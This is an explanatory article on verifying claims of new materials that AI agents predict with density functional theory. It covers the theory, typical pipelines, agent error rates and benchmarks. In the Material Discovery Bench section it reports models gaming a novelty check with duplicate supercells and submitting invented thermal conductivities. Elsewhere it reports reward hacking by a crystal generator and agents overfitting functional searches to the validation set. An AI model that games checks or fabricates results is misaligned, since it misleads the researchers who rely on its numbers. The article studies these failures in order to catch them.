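# Checking new materials that AI agents predict by quantum simulation

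## What a simulated claim of a new material asserts

In October 2026, a researcher working with a team of AI agents announced the design of a magnet, YBaMnFeO5, in Vals AI's *Two Room-Temperature Antiferromagnetic Semiconductor Candidates* (2026). As far as they could find, no laboratory had made it. They predicted a band gap of 2.35 electronvolts (eV) from a quantum-mechanical simulation of a crystal, not from a measurement of a sample.

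Chemists used to report a new inorganic compound after making it. Over the last fifteen years or so, they have also computed compounds in bulk and put the results in open databases, including Alexandria, the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database. Each of these contains roughly 100,000 compounds predicted to be stable, according to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026). The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of crystals that laboratories have made and measured, held about 200,000 entries in 2024, some of them duplicates.

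Agents, the newest addition, are language models that plan, run and interpret calculations through software tools with little human direction. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) connected one to Alexandria and asked for an untried solar-cell material. It returned a candidate and a synthesis plan in under five minutes. At that speed, readers will meet more claims, but the numbers behind them still nearly always come from density functional theory or a model trained on it.

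### What the simulation computes

Electrons hold the atoms of a crystal together, and solving the Schrödinger equation for all of those electrons would give the crystal's energy exactly. But the computation needed to solve it directly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so this works only for a few atoms at a time. Density functional theory (DFT), which Walter Kohn and collaborators introduced in 1964 and 1965, starts from a proof that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on their density at each point in space. A DFT program replaces the real electrons, which all repel one another, with fictitious ones that have the same density but move independently in a shared potential. It guesses a potential, calculates the electron levels and density, builds a new potential from that density, and repeats until the density and potential stop changing. It then reports the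 total energy for that arrangement of atoms and a list of electron levels.

The scheme would be exact except for one term, the exchange-correlation functional, which covers the quantum-mechanical part of the interaction between electrons. Kohn proved that one functional applies to all matter, but nobody knows its formula. Every calculation therefore uses an approximate functional, and Tran, Lehtola and colleagues (2026) count more than 600 of them in *Semi-Local Exchange-Correlation Approximations in Density Functional Theory*. The three that appear in most announcements of new materials are PBE, r2SCAN and HSE06, in increasing order of computing time. A functional that takes more computing time is not always better.

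Chemists usually want errors below 1 kcal/mol, about 43 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). Microsoft Research's *Breaking bonds, breaking ground* reports that existing functionals typically have errors 3 to 30 times that size. Microsoft's functional, Skala, a neural network trained on very accurate reference data, comes close to the target for the energies of small molecules without transition metals, but these are quite different from a magnetic oxide. Two DFT calculations on the same crystal can therefore disagree even when neither contains a mistake.

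### The terms in a typical announcement

A band gap is the energy range between a material's highest filled and lowest empty electron levels, and metals have none. For the phosphide Sr2ZnP2, the PBE functional gives a gap of 0.80 eV, while TB-mBJ, which has a better record on gaps, gives 1.50 eV. The lower value would make the material a poor solar absorber, and the higher value would make it a plausible one. Calculating gaps with DFT is also a problem in principle, because DFT is a theory of a crystal's lowest-energy state and a gap concerns what happens when an electron leaves that state. Materials Project's *Electronic Structure* explains that theory ties only the highest filled level DFT produces to a measurable energy.

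Formation energy is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, usually divided by the number of atoms. For barium titanate, BaTiO3, one takes the energy of the compound, subtracts the energies of one barium, one titanium and three oxygen atoms in their elemental forms, and divides by five. A negative result means the compound is more stable than its elements. This is a weak test of stability, because the compound must also be more stable than every other compound the same elements could form.

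The convex hull is the harder test. Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)* describes a plot of every phase by its composition and formation energy. The hull is the line a string would follow if stretched underneath the lowest points, and it gives the lowest energy that any compound or mixture of compounds can reach at each composition. Barium titanate is on the hull, and forming it from barium oxide and titanium dioxide releases 262 meV per atom.

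Hull distance is how far a compound's energy lies above (positive) or below (negative) the hull of the other phases. In the barium–zirconium–sulfur system, Pires and colleagues give a hull distance of −21 meV per atom for Ba4ZrS6, for which their agent found no report. When Ba4ZrS6 is included, Ba2ZrS4, which chemists have made, lies 7 meV per atom above the hull. A hull distance always depends on which competing phases are included, so it can change when more are added. It also normally refers to absolute zero. As a rough guide, Materials Project's *Glossary of Terms* treats values above 200 meV per atom as very large, but warns that the upper limit varies considerably between chemistries.

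Dynamical stability is the absence of any vibration that would lower the crystal's energy. A crystal can have an acceptably small hull distance and still be dynamically unstable, so that a small push sends its atoms toward a different arrangement. Physicists call the vibrations phonons, and an unstable one has an imaginary frequency in the calculation. In *VibroML*, Gouvêa and Rignanese (2026) found that the simple cubic form of the perovskite CsPbI3 is unstable and that a distorted version is more than 30 meV per atom lower in energy. Instability is common among machine-generated proposals. *VibroML* cites a benchmark, PhononBench, in which on average only 25.8% of the crystals from several leading generative models were dynamically stable.

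A machine-learned potential is a model trained on DFT results to predict energies and forces with a small fraction of the computation. Tuga-FF, the potential in the toolkit of Pires and colleagues, has an average error of 13.6 meV per atom on a standard benchmark. That error is measured against DFT, so it doesn't include DFT's own error relative to nature. A potential can also learn DFT's numerical flaws. In a random search on lithium fluoride, Gouvêa and Rignanese's potential produced structures with atoms crammed together and energies several eV per atom below the real crystal's. DFT gave similarly absurd energies for the same structures, so the flaw came from the calculations used to train the potential.

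### Four assertions in one sentence

A person who says "we found a new material" based on such calculations asserts that the compound can exist, that it has the predicted structure, that it has the stated property, and that nobody has made it before. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, and each requires different evidence.

Hull distance and phonon calculations are evidence about whether a compound can exist, but neither settles the question. Standard functionals typically get formation energies wrong by tens of meV per atom, which is about the margin by which most compounds are stable. When Pires and colleagues looked up compounds from published solid-state recipes, 59% were on the Alexandria hull and 92% were within 50 meV per atom of it. A small positive hull distance is therefore no reason to dismiss a prediction. But those compounds had already been made, so we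 can't infer from the 92% how often a compound near the hull can be made. Only synthesis can show that a compound exists, and a failed synthesis is limited evidence against it, since another route might have worked.

The calculation assigns each element to particular positions in the crystal. In a furnace, two similar elements may instead be distributed at random over the same positions, which is called site disorder. Heat favors this mixing through entropy, which calculations at absolute zero leave out (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*). Researchers usually check for disorder by fitting both an ordered and a disordered model to a powder X-ray diffraction pattern. Di Gianluca and colleagues melted together the ingredients of one database prediction, Hf2MoIr, and got a solid of roughly the expected kind, but the diffraction line that ordered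 molybdenum and iridium would have produced was missing. Diffraction may not distinguish order from disorder when the elements have similar numbers of electrons, as neighbors in the periodic table such as manganese and iron do (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*).

Strictly, the stated property belongs to the simulated crystal. A better functional, or a method beyond DFT, can test whether the value is right for that crystal. Testing whether it is right for the compound in the laboratory requires measuring a sample whose structure is already established. For Sr2ZnP2, the simulated and real crystals differed greatly. The one synthesis the agent found, from 2011, produced crystals with half of the zinc positions empty, and the agent acknowledged in its answer that these vacancies might change the gap it had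 predicted for the complete crystal.

A calculation cannot show whether someone has already made the compound. That takes a search, and the result depends on what is searched. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) notes that a structure is novel only relative to some reference set. The Materials Project labels compounds without a known experimental record "theoretical", and both agents and people rely on that label, but it is sometimes wrong. YSnCu had this label despite having an ICSD entry, and Di Gianluca and colleagues found the original paper in a literature search only after they had chosen the compound as a target. YSnCu formed in the predicted structure, so the first two assertions held, but a claim of novelty would have been false. For MgTi2NiO6, the claims about structure and novelty both failed, because the product matched a known disordered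 compound of the same composition better than it matched the ordered prediction.

Researchers define success differently. Di Gianluca and colleagues count a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Their criterion does not cover the compound's properties. Leeman and colleagues want anyone claiming a new material to explain how it differs from the known ones. Cheetham and Seshadri call a compound a "material" only when it has shown some use. By that definition, most announcements from simulation concern compounds, and calling them "new materials" overstates the claim.

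### The usual pipeline

The search tends to follow the same steps whether a person or an agent runs it. The order depends on computing time, so fast methods screen many candidates first and slow ones run only on those that pass.

1. Propose candidates. A generative model writes new crystal structures, or someone swaps elements in a known one. Pires and colleagues' agent, for instance, put zirconium in place of thorium in a known copper sulfide. The candidates are almost always fully ordered.
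2. Relax each structure, which means shifting the atoms until the forces on them nearly vanish. A machine-learned potential often replaces DFT here. In *GEM-x* (2026) the potential does a first pass, and DFT then relaxes the survivors again, first with the functional PBEsol and then with r2SCAN.
3. Compute the hull distance. The cheap version takes the energy from the potential, or uses a loose cutoff. *GEM-x* keeps anything within 150 meV per atom of a hull from PBE and PBE+U (PBE with an added term for localized electrons) and recomputes the rest of the way with r2SCAN. The choice of competitors can also be a shortcut: *Robust AI-Driven Discovery of Electronic Metal Phosphide Semiconductors* (2026) compares candidates only with compounds that experiments have confirmed.
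4. Compute the phonons. DFT phonons are expensive, so potentials do most of this work. *Enhancing Materials Discovery with Valence Constrained Design in Generative Modeling* (2025) screens with a potential and keeps DFT for checking selected results.
5. Compute the band gap or other property. PBE or PBE+U comes first, with HSE06 for a few finalists. A trained model can replace even the PBE step, and the one that Pires and colleagues use misses the TB-mBJ gap by 0.17 eV on average when it has only the structure to go on.
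6. Rank what is left, and check again for duplicates and known compounds, since relaxation can turn a novel-looking candidate into a familiar one.

The wording of an announcement does not show which version of each step the researchers used. In *Decoratypes* (2025), "stable" means within 26 meV per atom of a hull computed without the U term. The researchers left that term out to keep energies comparable across compositions and restored it only to calculate properties of the promising candidates. The meaning of "dynamically stable" varies even more. The valence-constrained study rejects a crystal for an imaginary frequency above 0.01 terahertz, whereas Gouvêa and Rignanese accept imaginary frequencies up to 1.5 terahertz if fewer than 2% of the modes are unstable.

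The order of the steps matters too. In *Uni2D* (2025), a search among two-dimensional compounds, 539 structures passed screens for symmetry, elastic stability and phonons that all ran on machine-learned potentials. Only 12 remained after DFT calculations of their hull distances. The earlier screens had not tested for competing phases, so the 527 rejections do not mean that the potentials failed 527 times, but anyone who had stopped at the phonon step would have announced 539 stable materials. Mistakes in the other direction are harder to spot, because a good candidate that a potential wrongly rejects never reaches DFT and does not appear in the published list.

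## Checking that the agent ran the calculation correctly

Before asking whether PBE or HSE06 suits a material, a reader needs to know that the agent ran the calculation it describes, with settings fine enough that tightening them would not change the answer. Most agents use the DFT programs VASP or Quantum ESPRESSO, which output an energy and electron levels even when the input describes the wrong physics. *AgenticMM* (Yuan and Hautier, 2026), a system that runs DFT on several materials at once, therefore records that a job has ended separately from the scientific check of its result.

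An agent may complete far more calculations than it gets right. In *An Agentic Framework for Autonomous Materials Computation* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o running inside the paper's agent had a completion rate of 97.92% on 80 VASP tasks but an accuracy of only 73.07%. Failed jobs are normal, so an announcement that mentions none has probably left them out. *LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a database project without agents in which 67.4% of workflows finished at the first attempt and 14.5% failed even after automatic repairs.

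### Setting up the crystal

The agent first builds the unit cell, the block of atoms that repeats to make the crystal. Typical mistakes are building a malformed structure or reusing an old geometry file from an earlier step. These mistakes often make the lattice constants, the lengths of the cell's edges, wrong. PBE usually gets these lengths right to about 1%. *From Experiments to Expertise* (Huang, 2026) reports an average error of 1.02% against experiment for 114 materials that an agent ran through the QMatSuite platform. *TritonDFT* (Hu, Talit and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' cells with strict DFT calculations that people had set up. The worst lattice constant in each cell was off by 5.5% to 10.1% on average, depending on the language model. A new compound's cell is worth rechecking if it is several percent larger or smaller than those of its close chemical relatives.

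The next check is on the pseudopotentials, which stand in for each atom's nucleus and inner electrons so that the program computes only the outer ones. Agents sometimes leave out a pseudopotential file, but this does little harm because the job stops. Mixing sets is worse, because total energies from different sets are not comparable and a hull distance that combines them is meaningless. The file names in the inputs for the compound and its competing phases show whether the agent mixed sets.

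The energy cutoff limits how fine a ripple in the electron waves the program can represent, and the k-points are the sample of wave momenta over which it averages. Raising either setting takes more computing time, so the typical error is to set them too low. A sign of this error is that the agent skipped the convergence test, which raises one setting until the energy stops changing. In *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the agent raised the cutoff with the k-points fixed, then added k-points at the chosen cutoff, aiming to converge the energy to within 1 meV per atom.

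Models that guess these settings often get them wrong. For TritonDFT's benchmark of 68 materials, experts used over 500 CPU-hours to find the settings that reach each of three accuracy levels with the least computation. GPT 5.2 chose settings accurate to 1 meV per atom in 47.1% of cases, and no other model exceeded 21.6%. With a tolerance of 20 meV per atom, GPT 5.2 reached 70.5%, GPT 5.1 39.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 9.0%. An error of 20 meV per atom is about as large as the hull distance of Ba4ZrS6 (−21 meV per atom), although part of the error cancels when the agent uses the same settings for every competing phase. Newer models probably do better, given the jump from GPT 5.1 to 5.2. The band gap may not have converged even if the energy has, because a coarse grid of k-points can miss the place where the empty levels reach their lowest energy, which makes the gap look too large.

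For compounds with d or f electrons, the agent must decide whether to add U and how large to make it. Leaving it out can affect more than the gap. *DFT-Agent Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PBE without U gives cobalt oxide (CoO) a false cell distortion, which adding U removes. The benchmark's reference answer contained the distortion, so an agent that refused to submit it scored zero. Borrowing a U value from work done with another program is also a mistake, because the same number can mean a different correction in each program, so a U value with no stated origin is a warning sign. After a failed attempt to reproduce a published result, Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous research*, added a rule against such borrowing to an agent's instructions.

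The starting magnetic order seems to cause the most trouble. The self-consistent loop settles into a solution near its starting guess, which may not be the one with the lowest energy. If the calculation starts with all the atomic moments parallel, it may never reach an arrangement in which they alternate. No model in the test by Hu and colleagues passed more than 6% of the magnetic materials. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, an agent submitted a run in which chromium oxide, Cr2O3, came out as a metal, although a converged run with the same functional gives alternating moments and a gap of 1.2 eV. That benchmark specifies the order and starting moments for its magnetic materials, whereas an agent with a new compound has to work them out. Inputs that cover only one order are a sign of trouble, as are final moments near zero on atoms that normally carry large ones, such as manganese.

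### Running the jobs and reading the results

Calculating a band gap takes several linked jobs. One relaxes the cell, another computes the electron density, and a third reads that density and computes the energy levels. Vegh and colleagues found that language models usually set up a single job correctly but make mistakes when linking jobs. They omit a later job, point it to the wrong density file, or write keywords that the program does not recognize. A reader can check that the later job read the file the earlier job wrote. LatticeMind makes such checks before it launches any job, and three fairly small models using it each reproduced all 44 of its reference values. On 23 of those cases, an agent that fixed mistakes only after a failed run got 71% right.

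Some steps can go wrong without an error message. In Quantum ESPRESSO, the job that computes the energy levels treats the material as nonmagnetic unless its input repeats the starting magnetization. In one of the QMatSuite tests, Huang asked an agent for iron's anomalous Hall conductivity, which measures a sideways current that depends on magnetism. The agent got zero and needed about three hours and 14 attempts to find the cause. Zero was an obvious error because iron is a familiar magnet, but a wrongly nonmagnetic result for a new compound might look plausible. Xia and colleagues describe a similar error, in which the model omits the VASP setting that turns on exact exchange (LHFCALC). The job then runs with an ordinary functional such as PBE, and the agent may report the gap as an HSE06 value. The input file shows whether LHFCALC was turned on.

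Jobs that fail to converge need repairs, and some repairs change the answer. When Wang and colleagues asked DREAMS where carbon monoxide sits on a platinum surface, seven of its eight final jobs failed. The agent proposed mixing in less of the new electron density at each step, which affects only how the calculation converges, and wider smearing, which spreads electrons over nearby levels and slightly alters the energy. The final energy difference between two sites was 0.104 eV, against 0.108 eV from a human expert, so the repairs did little harm. Repairs that alter the energy can do more harm when an agent applies them to a new compound but not to its competitors, because this shifts the hull distance. Comparing the first and last input files shows which settings the agent changed.

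Agents also differ in how far they reconsider their plans. DREAMS writes a full plan at the start and changes it when jobs fail or a step turns out to be missing. *AutoDFT* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the goals in advance, chooses each job's settings based on earlier results, and reviews successful jobs as well as failed ones. In the paper's example, a fixed plan for a thin slab of nickel may relax the slab as if it were a solid block, miss its ferromagnetism and reuse an unsuitable density.

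AutoDFT with GPT-5.2 succeeded on 94.1% of 34 tasks from VASP's documentation, compared with 82.4% for a version that planned everything at the start and 67.6% for a template with no language model. In repeated runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a fixed plan averaged 76.5%, a fixed plan with the model repairing crashes averaged 81.4%, and the full system averaged 91.2%, so most of the gain came from reconsidering settings and plans. After three changes of plan, AutoDFT accepts the current step even if its own review recommended another change. A reader should look for such steps in the log.

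In the last step, the agent reads off the result, which can look correct even if the calculation is incomplete. For instance, an agent might fit a curve to seven points when only three of the seven jobs finished. A completion marker at the end of each job's output shows that the job finished. Liu and colleagues checked that the program had run, that every required job had finished, that the running time was plausible, and that the agent had no network access. These checks, which also catch invented values, voided 26 of 1,648 scored runs (1.6%). Twenty of the 26 had answers that looked right, and six of those had merely named the wrong log file. Agents also make mistakes in their own analysis code. One using a DeepSeek model computed stresses of the correct size but with the signs reversed.

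### How agents did on problems with known answers

In the largest test of this kind, Huang (2026), in *Towards grounded autonomous research*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of 111 published papers that relied on Quantum ESPRESSO. Each paper got a fresh session with a soft limit of two to four hours. The agent read the paper, listed the values it would try to reproduce, ran the calculations and compared the results. Of 571 values, 75.8% came within 5% of the published value and 83.2% within 10%, with a median deviation of 0.9%.

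These rates cover only the calculations the agent chose to attempt, so they tend to leave out the hardest ones. In early runs, the agent also declined calculations it could do because it mistakenly concluded that the program lacked the feature, until Huang added two short reference files. An agent that can see the target value can also stop adjusting the calculation once its result matches. In the QMatSuite tests, an agent recommended the setting for iron that agreed best with the literature, but a later review session found that the result had not converged.

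The agent also raised substantive concerns about roughly 42% of the papers without being asked for criticism. Of its 88 concerns, 86 arose only after it had run a calculation, so rerunning calculations apparently finds errors that reading misses. For a single layer of tungsten disulfide, for example, it computed a splitting of 429 meV between two energy levels, while the paper gave 571 meV and experiments give 400 to 410 meV.

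An agent can also have the right reference value on file and never use it. In *Grounded autonomous research*, Huang describes a pipeline that chose to study altermagnets, a class of magnets whose atomic moments cancel. To calibrate its method, it computed the orbital magnetization of manganese telluride (MnTe), for which a published calculation gives 0.176 Bohr magnetons per cell. Its first result was 0.43, with the opposite sign. The agent rated its confidence as high because the result had the right symmetry. A separate review session, required to compare the result with the literature, found the published value and lowered the rating.

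Huang then ran the pipeline without the stage that makes the agent reproduce published results. This time the agent recorded the reference value of 0.176 in its notes, computed 0.066, and never compared the two in four rounds of review. Huang concludes that agents cite reference values without checking their results against them unless the procedure requires it.

Agreement with a reference isn't enough either. The full pipeline eventually came within 10% of the published value, but with a denser grid of k-points the result was 70% away from it, and the agent refused to certify the result as converged. Huang later found that the published value was also not converged. So a match with a single published calculation doesn't show that either result is right.

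The other tests differ in what they use as the correct answer:

| Test | Problems | Success | Average error | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMS, Wang and colleagues | Lattice constants of 27 elements | All 27 structures correct | 0.36% to 1.00%, by crystal type | DFT by human experts |
| TritonDFT, Hu and colleagues | Band gaps from a set of 68 materials | 5.7% to 70.5% of settings within 20 meV per atom | 0.34 to 1.90 eV | DFT with strict human settings |
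| AutoDFT, Yang and colleagues | Band gaps of 20 materials | 16 to 20 gaps obtained | 0.26 to 0.80 eV | Materials Project PBE values |
| QMatSuite, Huang | Structures and band gaps of 135 materials | 115 finished | 1.76 eV for 68 nonmetals | Experiment |

DREAMS had an easier task than the table shows, since its prompts included the experimental lattice constants. The 1.76 eV error in the QMatSuite test comes mostly from PBE, which usually gives gaps that are too small. AutoDFT's errors are harder to attribute to PBE because its reference values also came from PBE. Its formation energies were off by 0.29 to 0.41 eV per atom, roughly ten times the margin by which most compounds are stable. Differences between the agent's settings and the Materials Project's may explain part of that error, but energies this far off can't be used to calculate a reliable hull distance.

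### Separating the agent's error from the functional's

Lee, Ely and colleagues (2025), in *AGAPI-Agents*, measured the two kinds of error separately. Their agent looked up values in JARVIS-DFT, a database of finished DFT calculations, and they compared its answers with both the database and experiment. For each material, the errors add up:

(agent − experiment) = (agent − database) + (database − experiment)

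For all 53 materials that had a database band gap, the agent passed the value on unchanged, so its error against the database was 0.0 eV. Its average error of 0.495 eV against experiment therefore came entirely from the functional. The error varied greatly with the functional, from 1.42 eV with OptB88vdW, a fast functional, to 0.48 eV with MBJ and 0.27 eV with HSE06, although only six materials had HSE06 values.

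For the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, the agent added error. Its answers differed from the database by 3.56 kelvin on average, and the database differed from experiment by 3.38 kelvin. The agent's total error against experiment was 5.77 kelvin, less than the sum of the two, because some of the errors had opposite signs and partly canceled. Lee and colleagues think that the agent sometimes replaced the database value with one learned in training. For famous superconductors, the learned value was often closer to experiment, but the agent has no learned value for a new compound.

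The zero for band gaps shows that the agent copied the numbers faithfully, but it does not measure whether an agent can run a new calculation correctly. A useful check of that is to compare the agent's value with a careful recalculation using the same functional.

### What a credible report releases

A reader can check the steps above only if the report includes the files. A credible one releases:

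- the starting and final crystal structures;
- the complete input for every job, including those for competing phases, with the origin of any U value;
- the raw outputs, with their completion markers;
- convergence tests for the property announced, since a converged energy does not settle the gap;
- every magnetic order tried, with its energy;
- failed and canceled runs, with the repairs. Yuan and Hautier, for example, report 540 job attempts for five materials, of which 11 failed and five never started;
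- a log that links each reported number to an output file. Their protocol calls for a record of each planned job and a digital fingerprint of its inputs before submission, then the outcome afterward, which also guards against duplicate submissions;
- a known compound calculated the same way, next to its published value;
- a repeat of the agent's whole run, because Liu and colleagues found that scores on the same band-structure task varied more between runs than between the two agents they compared.

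The checker should first recalculate the electron density and energy levels of the released final structure. The calculation should start from scratch, with the same functional, U and initial magnetic moments but a higher cutoff and a denser k-point grid. It can reveal an old structure file, a missing setting, an unfinished run or a coarse grid. If the band gap changes by more than about 0.1 eV, or the energy by more than a few meV per atom, the announced numbers are not ready for the later checks.

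This recalculation repeats the agent's choice of magnetic order, so it can't test that choice. For a compound with magnetic atoms, the second job should start from a different order, in a cell large enough to hold it. If that job gives a lower energy per atom, the reported gap belongs to a state that the material would not adopt at low temperature.

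## What agents produced when asked to find new materials

When an agent repeats a published calculation, a reader can compare its result with the original. A search for new materials has no published answer, so the people who run it set pass criteria instead, and the results depend heavily on what those criteria leave out.

### Material Discovery Bench

In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven language models looked for an electrical insulator that conducts heat well. Chip designers want to stack memory directly on top of processors, because AI chips lose most of their energy moving data between the two. Stacked chips are hard to cool, since the insulating layers inside them (the dielectrics) conduct heat poorly. Silicon dioxide, the standard dielectric, conducts only about 1.4 watts per meter-kelvin, or W/(m·K). A submission passed if calculations showed all of the following:

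- a thermal conductivity above 20 W/(m·K);
- a dielectric constant below 10, since a high one slows signals in nearby wires;
- a Young's modulus of at least 20 GPa and a shear modulus of at least 6 GPa, which are modest demands on stiffness;
- dynamical stability.

The material also had to be new. Diamond already meets every limit on the list. The hard part is depositing such a material as a thin film on a chip, and the models had to write a recipe for that too. The list doesn't limit hull distance, so a candidate far above the hull could pass, which may be one reason the recipes did so badly.

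Each run used 30 to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The table gives the number of materials found per run and, for the four models with a published breakdown, the verdicts on their recipes.

| Model | Materials per run | Critically flawed | Could attempt, unlikely to work | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 65 (81%) | 14 (18%) | 1 (1%) |
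| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 214 (96%) | 10 (4%) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | – | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | – | – | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 143 (88%) | 20 (12%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | – | – | 0 |

Discovered Materials counts more than 500 previously unknown materials, one of which had a recipe that a reviewer would attempt. This total may use looser criteria than the per-run counts. At 1.7 materials per run, Fable 5 would have needed about 94 runs to produce its roughly 160 novel submissions, while Sol would have needed 20 runs to produce its 80. Either the models had very different numbers of runs, or some of the 500 materials missed one of the property limits.

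Experts in thin-film deposition wrote the rubric for the recipes. A language model graded each recipe against it, and the experts reviewed and calibrated the grading. The most common fault was that the recipe lacked a reasonable way to form the intended crystal. Some recipes, mostly from Opus 5 and Kimi K3, would have been dangerous to try.

The company was still trying to make the one plausible material when it published these results. It had made none of the candidates, so nobody had measured the thermal conductivity or any other property of a sample.

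Discovered Materials, a startup that builds AI agents to find chip materials, closed a $9 million seed round in August 2026, according to Evertiq's *US startup Discovered Materials closes $9 million seed round* (2026). A large count of candidates suits its business, and a finding that general-purpose models can't write recipes might too, since a specialist company could sell what those models can't do. The company has released the candidates publicly, so outsiders can recheck the calculations.

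The recipe verdicts are harder to check because the grader was calibrated against the experts' opinions, and no laboratory results show whether those opinions were right. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) warns that existing tests of synthesis planning may mostly measure rediscovery, because the model's training text already contains a route to the material. For a truly new compound, the grader would have no such route to draw on.

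The poor results on recipes fit other evidence. *Crucible* (2026) tested agents on *Crucible Bench*, a set of 1,078 chemistry tasks, and found that synthesis planning and closed-loop optimization were the two hardest areas. The agents often submitted chemically invalid results even when their tools had run without error.

### False successes and the checks that catch them

In one earlier run of Material Discovery Bench, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by building supercells, which are blocks of several unit cells treated as one larger cell. A supercell describes the same crystal with the same properties, but the benchmark's novelty check only tested whether the unit cell was unique. Opus 5 did the same thing 10 times in one run.

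A checker can find copies of the same crystal by reducing every submission to its primitive cell, the smallest block that repeats, before comparing it with the others. The comparison needs some tolerance, because moving one atom very slightly can make an exact reduction fail. A reader with only a published list can sort it by simplest formula and energy per atom, which puts copies of one crystal next to each other with nearly identical energies.

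In another run, Fable 5 made 15 submissions in a row with invented thermal conductivities. The model was supposed to submit only "measured" values, meaning values from a simulation it had run. The materials were diamanes, diamond-like sheets a few atoms thick with hydrogen on their surfaces, and the model went through them one thickness at a time. In its running commentary, it wrote that "each distinct composition adds a ~0.74-scoring candidate". Its table listed 684 W/(m·K) for C2H and 658 for C4H, both from simulations, and 660 for C3H, which it had marked as never measured.

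The invented 660 lies between two simulated values, so checking whether it looks reasonable would not expose it. Catching such a number requires recomputing every value from the submitted structure, or at least asking for the output file behind each one. The benchmark's instructions said that the grader would recompute thermal properties, so a wrong guess should have gained the model nothing there, but the same number would go uncorrected in an announcement that nobody recomputes.

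A reader needs both checks, because all 58 copies of a real crystal would pass a recomputation of their properties, and a new diamane with an invented conductivity would pass a comparison of primitive cells. Even if they pass both, 15 sheets that differ only in thickness are closer to one discovery than to 15. Discovered Materials reports less of this behavior from OpenAI's models, which instead tended to become confused in long runs.

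Generative models exploit gaps in their scoring too. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a generator whose reward grew without limit the further a proposed crystal fell below the hull. The generator learned to propose crystals of a single element, which made up 53.5% of the structures from one run that passed a benchmark as metastable, unique and novel. The researchers closed the gap by giving every single-element crystal a fixed penalty. They also warn that their reward and the benchmark share components, and that DFT was the only check that no reward used. The most useful check is therefore one the search was not optimizing against. A hull distance far below zero is also a reason to suspect an error before accepting the compound as stable.

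### Shortcuts in the search for a functional

Recomputing a value only helps if the method is sound, and agents have begun to design methods too. Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*, had agents at ByteDance write new functionals, starting from ωB97M-V, a leading human-designed functional for molecules. In each of about 400 rounds, a language model planned a change to the formula and wrote the code. An optimizer then fitted the parameters to one set of reaction energies, and the functional was scored on a second set, the validation set. The model also recorded why each attempt had worked or failed, for use in later rounds.

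The best result, SAFS26-a, had a typical error of 3.70 kcal/mol, about 9% lower than the 4.07 of ωB97M-V. GAS22, found by an earlier automated search without language models, had already reached 3.77.

The researchers also ran the search without penalties for breaking basic physics. Every top-scoring functional then broke at least three of four conditions, and most broke all four. The best of them, SAFS26-x, shows how:

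- Swapping the labels "spin up" and "spin down" should change nothing. SAFS26-x contained a term that changes sign under the swap, which helped it fit molecules with unpaired electrons, such as oxygen. The resulting discrepancy was 350 times the tolerance.
- In a uniform gas of electrons, the exchange energy has a known value. SAFS26-x missed it by 1.67%, against a tolerance of 0.5%, because a small neural network in the formula did not vanish there.
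- Stretching or shrinking a molecule uniformly should leave one factor in the exchange formula unchanged. Here the deviation was about 120 times the tolerance.
- The energy should not depend on the grid of points over which the program integrates. SAFS26-x estimated how the density curves by comparing neighboring grid points, so a finer grid gave a different answer. The shift reached 0.100 kcal/mol, nearly seven times the limit.

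SAFS26-x still beat ωB97M-V by 6.6% on the benchmark, so its score did not reveal the problem, but testing the four conditions directly does. When the search penalized violations of all four, the best functional, SAFS26-b, passed them with a 5.9% gain. SAFS26-a meets only the first three.

The conditions did not stop agents from taking a subtler shortcut, which was to freeze the parameters of the current best functional and add a small correction. In the most extreme case, from a version of the search with less built-in variety, an agent froze 61 of 65 parameters and fitted only four. The resulting functional had the lowest validation error of any candidate, 3.64 kcal/mol, but its error on a test set that the search had never used was 4.09, worse than the 3.64 of ωB97M-V. Hundreds of small changes, each kept because it improved the validation score, had in effect fitted the functional to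 the validation set. Doubling one search from 400 to 800 rounds likewise improved validation scores slightly but made test scores much worse. A test set used only once, at the end, reveals this overfitting.

Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani (2026), in *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation*, repeated the exercise with newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and with stricter checks. ByteDance's team had evaluated each functional on electron densities from ωB97M-V. Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani also tested their chosen functional, O159, on densities computed with O159 itself. O159 passed the four conditions, and its test error was 11.7% lower than that of ωB97M-V. Most of that gain did not carry over to 36 datasets from a different collection, where O159's average normalized error was 1.139, compared with 1.144 for ωB97M-V. Both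 searches used molecules, so neither result shows that these functionals would improve band gap predictions for crystals.

### What laboratories have made

Most agent searches stop at the calculation. *Scaling LLM Agents for Materials Design through Hierarchical Collective Reasoning* (2026) describes HiMatGen, a team of agents that looked for new crystals in six chemical systems. HiMatGen found about eight stable, unique and novel crystals per system, compared with 4.83 for a single GPT-6 Astra agent and 4.17 for a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent. Crystals counted as stable if they were within 100 or 200 meV per atom of the hull, which is a generous threshold.

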